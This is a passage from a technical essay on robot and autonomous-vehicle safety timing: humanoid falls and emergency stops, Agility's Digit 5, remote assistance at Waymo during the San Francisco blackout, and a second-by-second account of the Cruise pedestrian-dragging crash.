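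A full-sized robot would have more time because it falls more slowly, but Goswami and colleagues left testing one to future work. They also assumed that the robot has the position of everything around it, that none of it moves, and that all the robot's motors still have power. A bystander walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.4 m in the 0.9 seconds of the first pendulum example, and could walk into the sector the robot is steering its fall towards. Newer research on falling has mostly focused on protecting the robot, so steering falls away from people remains unproven for full-sized robots.

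Agility takes a simpler approach with Digit 5, its newest humanoid, which watches for people and moves away, stops or sits down when they come near. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. A lower robot releases less energy if it falls and cannot reach as far. Lowering its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 m reduces that energy from about 420 to 235 J.

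The robot has to sit down before an approaching person comes within its reach. If sitting down takes one second and the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, a 1.6 m robot must begin while they are still at least 3.2 m away. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility and its partner FORT Robotics plan to extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors, which could help at blind corners. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so there is no public record yet of how well this works.

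### What a remote human can do about falls

SafeFall's 410 ms of warning is slightly shorter than the fastest remote response, so the G1 would hit the ground before an operator's command took effect. Digit's 1.17 seconds would leave the fastest operator about 0.7 seconds and a slow operator none. Even the fastest operator would have no useful command to send, because the robot can switch to its recovery controller on its own within a few hundredths of a second, and an emergency stop that cuts motor power would make it fall.

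Operators can do much more before anything goes wrong. They can choose a route without stairs, ledges or wet floors, and keep the robot at least one and a half times its own height from people. For Digit, that distance is 2.4 m, plus an allowance for people walking towards it. They can also slow the robot down so that it needs a shorter step to stop. For a robot like the one in the pendulum example, the capture point is 30 cm ahead of the centre of mass at 1 m/s and 15 cm ahead at half that speed. Slowing down does little to soften a fall, because a 48 kg robot walking at 1 m/s has only 24 J of kinetic energy, compared with 420 J of potential energy from its height.

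Some causes of falls develop slowly enough for a person to notice. A drifting sensor, a growing delay in the control software or a weak battery may show in the robot's data well before it stumbles. An operator who sees one of these can have the robot sit down somewhere clear, then take it out of service.

After a fall, the operator should first find out whether anyone is underneath or hurt, and call someone on site if the cameras don't show it clearly. The robot must not stand up until this is known. A safeguard has to enforce this, because a robot whose control policy combines falling with standing up may start to rise on its own, pushing hard against whatever is below. The space above the robot also matters. *ROOF* (2026) deals with robots that have to get up beneath an obstacle, where they need to make room for themselves without losing their support.

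A fall may also damage the robot. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot in China that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. After such a fall, the operator should keep the robot down and people away from it until someone on site has made it safe.

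## Stopping a robot that must balance to stand

The emergency stop on a typical industrial robot cuts the power to its motors. This works for a bolted-down arm because the base can't tip over and spring-loaded brakes grip the joints once the current stops. The arm may move a few more centimetres, but then it stays where it is.

A standing humanoid has no stopped state that reliably keeps it upright. If its joints have no brakes, cutting the power makes the knees and hips give way. Without any resistance, its centre of mass would drop half a metre in 0.32 seconds, although friction in the gears slows a real robot. Brakes on every joint would hold the robot's pose, but it would stay up only if it was almost still when they locked. Suppose the centre of mass is 1 m above the floor and 10 cm behind the toes. If the joints lock while the robot is moving forward at more than about 0.3 m/s, it tips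 over its toes and cannot take a step to catch itself.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop by what happens to the motor power.

| Stop category | Motor power | Bolted-down arm | Balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Brakes hold the joints | Falls, unless it is already seated or supported |
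| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | Slows smoothly, then brakes hold the joints | Can stop walking and sit down, but falls if the power goes while it is still standing |
| 2 | Stays on | Holds its position | Stands still and keeps balancing |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so every emergency stop has to end with the motors off. A humanoid that has stopped walking but is still standing will fall when it loses power. A category 1 stop therefore has to include getting the robot into a posture that is stable without power, such as sitting or kneeling.

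Category 2 suits a short pause, for example to let someone walk past. The motors can still move the robot, so on an arm a safety controller usually monitors the joints during the pause and cuts the power if one of them moves. That doesn't work for a humanoid, which sways constantly and may have to take a step to stay upright if someone bumps into it. Cutting the power during that step would make the robot fall, but a monitor that allows steps will also fail to detect the beginning of some dangerous movements.

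### How Digit's emergency stop developed

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company learned this with Digit. The third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop.

Agility then added a safety controller, but placed it outside the robot, and Digit fell over when communication between the two failed. The company doesn't explain why, but the lost signal probably triggered a stop. Safety links usually work this way because a broken cable could otherwise prevent the system from detecting that someone had pressed the stop button. Stopping a robot arm interrupts production for a few minutes, but with Digit the rule created a new hazard, because a communication fault could make the robot fall.

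The next version of Digit had an onboard safety controller, a control pendant for on-site staff, and a category 1 stop that also works if communication fails. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. The same report says the emergency stop halts all movement immediately, which can't be literally true of a robot that needs time to stop safely.

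heise also reports that the onboard controller meets performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades for safety equipment. This grade permits between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, far too little to test such a figure. Even at the worst permitted rate, the expected number of dangerous failures in that time is 0.07. Confirming the rate from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without a single dangerous failure. The grade also applies only to the safety controller. Digit's balance depends on its motors, its motion sensors and the software that coordinates them as well.

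Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers. Tech Briefs (2025) reported that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at the 2025 Automate trade show that "zero" humanoids could safely share a space with people. She also complained that the industry lacked even a basic red button to stop a robot.

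### Requesting a stop and carrying it out

A remote operator, a colleague with a pendant or the robot's own safety controller can request a stop. The robot itself must carry it out, because only the robot can control its balance as it stops.

China's first national standards for humanoids call for the robot to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 ms and recommend that each joint's controller run every millisecond, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). At those rates, a 1.3-second stop involves 65 whole-body calculations and 1,300 adjustments at every joint. A remote operator whose video is at least 150 ms old can't supply any of them.

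The same applies to someone standing beside the robot. Agility is working with FORT Robotics, a maker of industrial safety equipment, on a pendant for Digit 5, and Koetsier writes that it lets a manager hit the brakes "in an instant". The pendant shortens only the time it takes to request a stop. Once the robot receives the request, it takes just as long to stop as it would for an operator in another city.

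The robot also needs a rule for deciding when it has lost its link to the operator. In the Luxembourg driving tests, the reply to a command occasionally took 120 ms. A robot that treated 100 ms without a reply as a lost link would have stopped during those delays, although nothing was wrong. A 500 ms limit would prevent these false alarms, but at 1 m/s the robot would walk half a metre before beginning to stop. If the robot stops in a controlled way, a false alarm only delays it, so the designer can choose the shorter limit.

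Even when a person drives a humanoid's movements directly, the robot has to stay upright on its own if they take off the headset or lose the connection.

### How long a controlled stop takes

Pearl's launch report on Digit 5, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026), gives no stopping or sitting times, and neither does Tangermann's. The pendulum model from the section on falls allows a rough estimate.

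To stop walking, a robot has to put a foot on its capture point, just as it does to recover from a push. If its centre of mass is 1 m above the floor and it is walking at 1 m/s, that point is 32 cm ahead. Swinging the leg there takes about 0.3 seconds. The body then slows as it moves over the foot, its speed falling by a factor of 2.7 every 0.32 seconds. After about another second it is down to 5 cm/s, which is close enough to standing still. In all, the robot needs about 1.3 seconds and 0.6 m to stop.

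Sitting down takes longer than a fall because the robot has to brake on the way. It needs about 0.8 seconds to lower its centre of mass by half a metre if it accelerates downward at 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity for the first half of the distance and brakes at the same rate for the second. While it brakes, its legs carry 1.3 times its weight.

The table adds 0.1 seconds for the robot to detect a person, and assumes that the person keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

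| Manoeuvre | Time from the person coming too close | Distance needed, before margins |
|---|---|---|
| Sit down from standing still | 0.9 s | 1.5 m |
| Stop from 0.5 m/s | 1.1 s | 2.2 m |
| Stop from 1 m/s | 1.4 s | 2.9 m |
| Stop from 1 m/s, then sit down | 2.2 s | 4.2 m |

These distances only prevent the robot and the person from colliding. To keep the person out of range of a fall until the robot is seated, the designer has to add the robot's height. For a robot 1.8 m tall, that increases the distance in the last row to about 6 m. Many warehouse aisles don't have 6 m of clear view around a corner.

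Halving the walking speed shortens the stopping time by only a quarter of a second, because the robot still has to finish its step and settle. But it reduces how far the robot itself travels before it stops from 0.7 m to about 0.35 m. The new Chinese standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily.

When a remote human requests the stop, their response time adds to the time the robot takes to stop. A robot walking at 1 m/s covers about 1 m before it stands still with the fastest remote response calculated earlier (0.45 seconds), and 3.3 m with the slow one (2.72 seconds).

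All of this assumes that the balance software works. If the policy has gone wrong, it may not carry out the controlled stop, and the safety controller can then only cut the power. Many machines therefore have a time limit on a category 1 stop, after which the power goes off regardless. For a robot that needs two seconds to stop and sit, the limit might be three. A shorter limit makes working robots fall, while a longer one gives a faulty robot more time to thrash about. Even in three seconds, a robot walking at 1 m/s can travel 3 m.

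A second, simpler balance controller that can only stop the robot and make it sit would ease this problem. The Digit fall predictor described earlier already hands over to a separate controller when it predicts a fall. Such a backup helps against bad software but not against a failed motor or tilt sensor, since both controllers need those parts.

### Digit 5

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, the robot that moves away, stops or sits down near people. Agility intends it to work without barriers. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) lists three layers of protection: AI that detects people and triggers a stop or an evasive movement, lights and sounds that warn them, and an independent safety controller. In *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst says that safety decisions stay on the robot and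 that the safety system can intervene without a cloud connection. The company's fleet software only coordinates the work. Given the times above, keeping safety decisions on the robot is the right design.

Agility has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. The company reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, though the orders depend on meeting agreed milestones and specifications.

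So far, the safety of Digit 5 around people is a company claim. In McKinsey's undated interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility described the problem as hard but solved. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still called it a development objective. The 65,000 hours of operation come from earlier models working behind barriers, so they are little evidence of how Digit 5 behaves when someone walks up to it. An earlier Digit passed what Agility called an "OSHA-recognized" safety test (OSHA is the US workplace safety regulator), but that robot had different legs and weighed less. Digit 5 detects people using a computer from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA has said that the testing company TÜV Rheinland is inspecting the computer for certification readiness, a step before certification.

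The promotional video shows that the robot can kneel when someone comes round a corner, but not how often it fails to. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, says that polished demonstrations leave out the rare and messy situations that determine whether a robot is safe. A buyer would want to know how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person, and how often it falls while stopping or sitting with a full 22.7 kg load in its arms.

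Early customers should get the robot in the first half of 2027, with general sales planned for the end of that year. The logistics company GXO will open two more sites with Digit 4 in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 when it becomes available, so barriers will remain in use for some time.

### A person already within reach

According to Tech Briefs, Wise distinguished cooperatively safe robots, which can share a space with a person without touching the same things, from collaboratively safe robots, which can hold an object while a person is holding it too. Agility claims only cooperative safety for Digit 5, which it describes as working near people "at a safe distance". The design is meant to prevent anyone from being within arm's reach of the robot.

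Stopping a walking robot may not protect a person in its path. A robot walking at 1 m/s towards someone 50 cm away hits them before it can stop, because it needs 0.7 m, including the distance it covers while reacting. At 0.5 m/s, it stops about 15 cm short. If the person is standing where the robot's braking step should land, the robot has to step elsewhere, step on them or lose its balance.

Sitting down can be worse, because a robot that kneels pushes its knees forward and one that sits back moves its hips backwards, so either could hit a person close in front or behind. The folding legs can also trap a hand, as in the clamping cases described earlier. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, against 48 kg for the Digit in the fall tests. With its centre of mass at 1 m, it can release about 1,270 J in a fall. Lowering its centre of mass to half a metre leaves about 630 J, still more than the lighter robot's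 420 J when standing.

When a person is this close, the robot's least bad reaction is usually to freeze or slow its arms while its legs keep balancing, and to sit down only once the person has stepped back. In the McKinsey interview, Agility mentioned powering off parts of the robot when a person is near. Cutting power to only the arms would let the legs keep balancing, but limp arms may drop whatever the robot is carrying on the person's feet, and suddenly losing up to 22.7 kg from in front of its body would push the robot off balance. Holding the arms still under power avoids both problems.

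Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the robot's reaction depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". This is sensible, since no single reaction is right at every distance. But the detector has to estimate the distance correctly, or the robot could kneel onto someone it should have stood still for.

### ISO 25785-1

No published standard sets out how such a robot should stop. ISO 25785-1 is meant to be the first safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively, but it is still an early draft.

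ISO (2026) registered the proposed standard as a committee draft between 1 May and 1 June 2026, and the committee then began its consultation. Once the committee agrees on the text, it goes to ISO's national member bodies as a draft international standard, which at least 75% of those voting must approve. A final draft needs the same share. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That would put publication in mid-2028, about half a year after Agility plans to start selling Digit 5 generally.

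Novanta, which takes part in the working group, writes that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Under this approach, the standard might require that stopping a robot never makes it fall on anyone, but let the manufacturer decide whether it sits, kneels or stays on its feet. This makes sense while designs are changing so quickly, but it makes the tests that prove the outcome more important.

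Manufacturers have a large part in writing the standard. Agility proposed it, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Tech Briefs names an Agility employee as project leader in the American delegation, alongside people from the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the trade body A3. The manufacturers know the failures at first hand, but they also have products to sell. The vote by national bodies gives some protection against a standard that fits one company's robot too closely.

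According to ISO, the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to shows like the one in Urumqi. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid that a remote human steers all day, although such a robot falls just as easily when its power is cut. The draft presumably does cover a warehouse humanoid that works autonomously and occasionally asks a remote human for help.

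## Failures that leave time for remote help

A humanoid that has sat down safely can wait while someone in another city works out what went wrong. Four conditions make a failure slow enough for that:

- The robot stays as it is without any effort from its motors or software.
- It holds little energy, whether from speed, height or a load it has lifted.
- It is not pressing on anyone.
- It is somewhere it can stay without causing harm.

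A designer can test all four by imagining that the robot loses power and its network link at the moment of failure and gets no help for ten minutes. The failure is slow if nothing gets worse in that time.

The humanoid standing before a blocked aisle is a borderline case by this test, because it would fall if it lost power. It can reasonably stand and wait for a short time while its balance software is working normally. If the wait will be longer, it should move out of the way and sit down before it asks for help.

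| Failure | Slow if | Urgent if |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked path | The robot is seated, clear of other traffic | It is blocking a fire exit |
| Unrecognised object | The robot has not touched it | The object is leaking or smoking |
| Failed pick | The object is back on the shelf or flat on the floor | It is hanging from the gripper or over the edge of the shelf |
| Robot lying on the floor | Nobody is underneath and the battery is undamaged | It is lying on someone, or the battery is overheating |

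A failed pick can become urgent without warning. A 5 kg box left overhanging a shelf 1.5 m up may stay there for an hour, but once it tips, it reaches the floor in 0.55 seconds. As with a slipping load, the robot should make the box safe before asking for help. An unrecognised object is easier to deal with because the remote human only has to identify it or say whether to leave it alone, and the robot can plan its own movements.

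### What remote staff may do

Driverless vehicle companies have published some of the most detailed accounts of remote help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares their answers.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets its remote staff give only information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure (Aurora, 2026). They cannot steer, brake or accelerate the trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck has to keep itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

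Waymo, which had more than 3,000 driverless taxis in six US cities at the time, works in a similar way. According to Waymo's reply to the senator, its remote staff do not watch the cars. A car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request to an available agent with the right training. The agent may check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion. On average, an answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to look at the situation. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving itself, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent replies. Waymo says these requests are not designed to help avoid collisions.

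| Company | What remote staff may do | Who controls the vehicle's motion | Time figures given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | The vehicle | Network delay of 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | The car | Answers in "a matter of seconds"; network delay of 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
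| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | The remote human, when driving | None |

Response time matters much more in Tesla's arrangement. At 16 km/h, a car travels 2 m before the fastest remote response calculated earlier takes effect, and 12 m before the slow one does.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests means little because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point, but Waymo could publish how often an answer from remote staff changed what the car did, which would show how much the service depends on people.

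Markey's office is concerned about network delay, which reaches 300 ms at one company. That delay hardly matters for a car that has stopped somewhere safe, and the number of agents available matters far more. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars, so requests would queue when more than about 2% of the fleet needed help at once.

A remote agent can answer promptly and still be wrong. Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, into a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The office asks whether network delay had given the agent an outdated view. Delay seems unlikely to be the main cause, because a bus normally keeps its sign out for much longer than a quarter of a second. Allowing a car to reject bad advice protects people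 only if the car can detect that the advice is bad.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), mobile networks also failed.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of a San Francisco blackout, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars coped well at first but ran into difficulty as the blackout continued into the evening.

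A small overload can cause long waits, so a service that has worked well for months can fail within an hour. Suppose 70 agents are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 70 requests a minute. If the cars send 80, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait more than four minutes. If the cars sent only 65 requests a minute, most would get an answer almost at once.

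*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is roughly one stop for every four or five dark traffic lights crossed, although some stops may have had other causes.

Each stalled car met the first three conditions for a slow failure. It stood on four wheels, was not moving and was not pressing on anyone. On an empty street, it could have stayed there all night. But video shown at a city hearing in March 2026 included fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos. The arrival of a fire engine made the failure urgent, though the car itself had not changed.

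Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Even a small number is serious, because a fire or a cardiac arrest can get much worse in the minutes a crew is blocked.

The emergency services could not easily get the cars moved either, because the hotline meant as a backup was also slow. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called this hotline, which Waymo runs for emergency crews, 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold. According to the county transport authority (SFCTA)'s summary of the hearing, Waymo blamed the same surge in requests for the delays in both remote help and the hotline.

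The order in which staff free the cars also matters. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may spend a minute on a car that cannot move until the one in front does. A car with a fire engine behind it should go to the front of the queue, but somebody has to know the fire engine is there.

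Philip Koopman, who studies driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. The two are hard to separate here because Waymo had programmed the cars to ask for confirmation and needed enough staff to give it.

During the blackout, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. It also does not help if something else, such as an earthquake, confuses hundreds of cars at once. In that case, a car must be able to get out of the road by itself if its request goes unanswered for, say,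 30 seconds.

### Confusion at freeway speed

On a freeway, a car that can't determine how to proceed already fails the second condition because it is moving fast. If it stopped in its lane, it would fail the fourth.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after the cars had repeatedly driven into active roadworks. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 5 November alone, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

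Waymo then stopped using freeways across the US, its second freeway pause of the year. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

A car travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) covers 29 m a second. If a remote agent takes five seconds to answer, the car travels 145 m in that time, far enough to pass the entrance to a closure and reach the people working inside it. Slowing down gives the agent more time but risks a rear-end collision. If the car stops in its lane, a vehicle 150 m behind it and still travelling at 65 mph reaches it in about five seconds unless that driver brakes.

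Waymo has a tool for cars that stop partly in a fast lane. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed, a car moving at 20° to the lane takes about 12 seconds to move one lane's width sideways. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. The tool could help once traffic behind has stopped or slowed, but 12 seconds is too long when vehicles are approaching at full speed.

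Remote help also depends on the car sending a request. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the mistake doesn't trigger a request, and Waymo's agents do not watch cars that haven't sent one. The three cars that entered the same kind of closure on one day may well have shared a fault in their software or maps. More agents or a faster network would not have corrected the mistake, because the cars didn't detect it.

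### The Cruise collision, second by second

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The most precise timings come from the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The report consists of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into one timeline.

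The pedestrian was crossing against a red signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. Times in the table start when the Cruise car touched her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking. The Cruise car is in the next lane, doing 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 s | The car's software commands braking and steering |
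| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a mismatch between the wheel speeds and begins to stop the car |
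| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop, about 6 m from the first |

Exponent and Koopman disagree on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the software had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the lane at that moment, which left no time to react. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman argues that the car should have treated the crash beside it as a warning. Exponent's figures support him, because a car at that speed needs a little over one second to brake to a stop and the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. In either case, only the car could have acted. If a remote human had reacted to her landing in the lane with the fastest response calculated earlier, the car would have had about a third of a second left to brake,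 much less than it needed to stop.

The second movement had a different cause. After a collision, the software used the last known positions of nearby objects to identify which part of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidars. They could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.

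After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Because it had concluded that this was a side collision, it followed Cruise's programming and tried to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it drove on to find another place to stop. If it had classified the collision correctly or its map had been right, it would probably have stayed where it was.

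The vehicle reached 12 km/h. According to the investigation, it could have continued for up to 30 m if the wheel speeds had not triggered the stop. The whole time it was moving, a camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person.

### When the remote staff connected

Cruise's remote staff worked in Scottsdale, Arizona, according to Fortune (2024). The car sent them a three-second video of the collision. One agent described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and the other said the car "was already pulling over to the side". These accounts come from notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week later. One agent declined to speak to Quinn Emanuel, and the other did not respond.

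The car had stopped for a twentieth of a second before moving off, too briefly for anyone to intervene. If an agent had connected exactly five seconds after the impact and sent a stop command with the fastest remote response, 0.45 seconds, the command would have taken effect about a third of a second before the car began to stop on its own. An agent who first had to understand the scene would have acted later.

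If the car had stayed still after its first stop, the same agents would have connected about three seconds later, with the pedestrian still under it. One look at the left camera would have shown them her legs, and they would only have needed to tell the car to stay there, without driving it or finding a route. When emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote staff to keep the car still.

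Remote staff would still have had little time, because a badly injured woman was under the car and needed help at once. They could not have lifted the car off her, but they could have kept it still, spoken to bystanders through it and called an ambulance. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, who received a bystander's call after two minutes.

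The remote staff's actions that night also suggest that more time would not have guaranteed good judgement. They classed the crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise's first alert to its employees repeated that. A second video arrived after three minutes and showed the collision but not the dragging. More than six hours passed after the crash before anyone clearly told Cruise's crisis team that the car had moved with her underneath, although agents had been connected while it happened. A remote human deciding whether a car may move needs a live view of the ground around it and clear instructions to assume the worst until that view shows otherwise.

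Koopman concludes that a brief wait for remote staff is justified after a collision, even under public pressure to keep traffic moving. He says the car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath it. He suggests that complaints about stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic may have encouraged the opposite design. San Francisco's power cut later showed that those complaints had merit, but a blocked lane is much easier to put right than the harm done by dragging a pedestrian.

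Waymo describes a different approach in its reply to Markey. It says that a collision alert is designed to reach an agent in about 100 ms, and that the car is designed to pull over with or without the agent's confirmation. The agent still needs seconds to look, and by then the car may be moving. On a freeway, where the next vehicle may arrive within five seconds, pulling over at once can be safer. But on a city street with a 25 mph limit, like the one where the Cruise car stopped, a car that can't rule out a person underneath should wait.

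## Which safety functions must be onboard

A designer has to decide which failures a robot must handle alone before it starts work, because there is no time to settle the question during a fall. The decision takes five steps:

1. List every way the robot could injure someone or break something, including while it is stopping.
2. Estimate the shortest credible time to harm for each hazard. If no action helps after some earlier moment, such as when a box leaves the fingertips, use the time to that moment instead.
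3. Judge how severe the harm could be, whether it would heal and how many people it could affect.
4. Measure the worst-case response time of every safeguard on the finished robot.
5. Assume the network link is down, strike out the safeguards that need it, and check whether any of the others is fast enough.

If no onboard safety function is fast enough to prevent a failure, the designer has to change the robot, its task or the workplace. If one is fast enough, the severity of the failure determines how reliable that function has to be.

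Step 4 uses the worst case because an average would hide responses as slow as the 1.42 seconds in the Japanese stop-button experiment. "Credible" excludes freak events, but not a worker stepping out from behind a shelf, which happens every day.

It is reasonable to assume that the link is down, even though networks usually work, because the same event can cause both an emergency and a network failure. In San Francisco, mobile networks failed during the power cut that left Waymo's cars waiting for remote help.

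### A humanoid carrying a box

Suppose a humanoid carrying a 5 kg box walks through a warehouse at 1 m/s, among people who walk at 1.6 m/s. The times below come from the tests and calculations described earlier, which involve different machines, so they are only a rough guide. If a remote human had to intervene, 0.45 to 2.72 seconds would pass before the robot began to respond.

| Hazard | Shortest credible time | Possible harm | Onboard response | Main protection |
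|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: the arm hits a hand | 4 ms until the force peaks | Bruised or broken hand | 10 ms | Speed limit, padding |
| Clamping: the arm presses a hand against a shelf at 1 cm/s | 0.19 s until the force passes 140 N | Crushed hand | Up to 0.28 s | Slower movement near hard surfaces, automatic release |
| Slip: the grip gives way completely | 0.06 s until the box leaves the fingertips | Injured foot | About 0.07 s | Grip force in reserve, grip reflex |
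| Fall: a push gives the robot a speed of 1 m/s | 0.27 s until no single step can save it | Severe head or crushing injury | 0.32 s | Distance from people, balance control |
| Human approach: someone steps out from a corner 0.6 m away | 0.23 s until they meet | Worker knocked down | 1.4 s | A wider turn, a sensor at the corner |
| Stuck state: a pallet blocks the aisle and the robot has sat down | Minutes or hours | Late delivery | None needed | Remote human |
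| Ambiguous instruction: "leave it by the door", but there are two doors | No limit while the robot waits | Depends on what the robot does if it guesses | Waits | Remote human |

In the first five rows, even the onboard response is too slow for the worst case, so the robot also needs precautions that are in place before anything goes wrong. Onboard functions are still worth having because most pushes and slips are milder. After a push half as hard as the worst case, the robot has 0.69 seconds to place its foot and needs only 0.32.

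The clamping comparison is somewhat pessimistic because 0.28 seconds was the longest contact in the SafePR tests and includes the time the robot spent letting go. To pass even on that figure, a designer would limit the arm to about 7 mm/s wherever it could press a hand against something hard.

A remote human can handle the cases in the last two rows because the robot can wait. But the robot may not recognise that an instruction is ambiguous. If it walks to the wrong door and someone is standing there, the hazard becomes a human approach or an impact, with a fraction of a second to react. The onboard protections therefore have to work even when the robot has misunderstood its task.

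### Process safety time and fault-tolerant time

Other industries have used versions of this test for decades. In chemical plants, process safety time is the interval between a failure and the accident it would cause if no safety function acted. If a stuck valve would make a tank overflow in 20 minutes, the shut-off system has to detect the problem and close the supply well within that time, and a common rule of thumb is to use no more than half of it. Engineers often count on a control-room operator to prevent an accident only if the operator has at least about ten minutes to act, which is far longer than any of the times in the first five rows of the table.

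The vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 has a similar concept, the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from when a fault occurs to when it could create a dangerous situation. The vehicle must both detect the fault and react to it within that interval. If it can't reach a safe state soon enough, it needs an emergency mode that keeps it safe until it can. One such mode for a humanoid would be balancing under power while it sits down.

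Both intervals start with the fault, while time to harm starts with the first detectable sign. The difference matters when a safeguard fails silently. Suppose the humanoid's person detector freezes just as someone comes within range. If the detector checks itself every 0.1 seconds, the robot can stop from 1 m/s in the 2.9 m calculated earlier. If it checks itself once a second, the robot and the person together cover another 2.3 m before braking begins, which raises the required distance to about 5.3 m.

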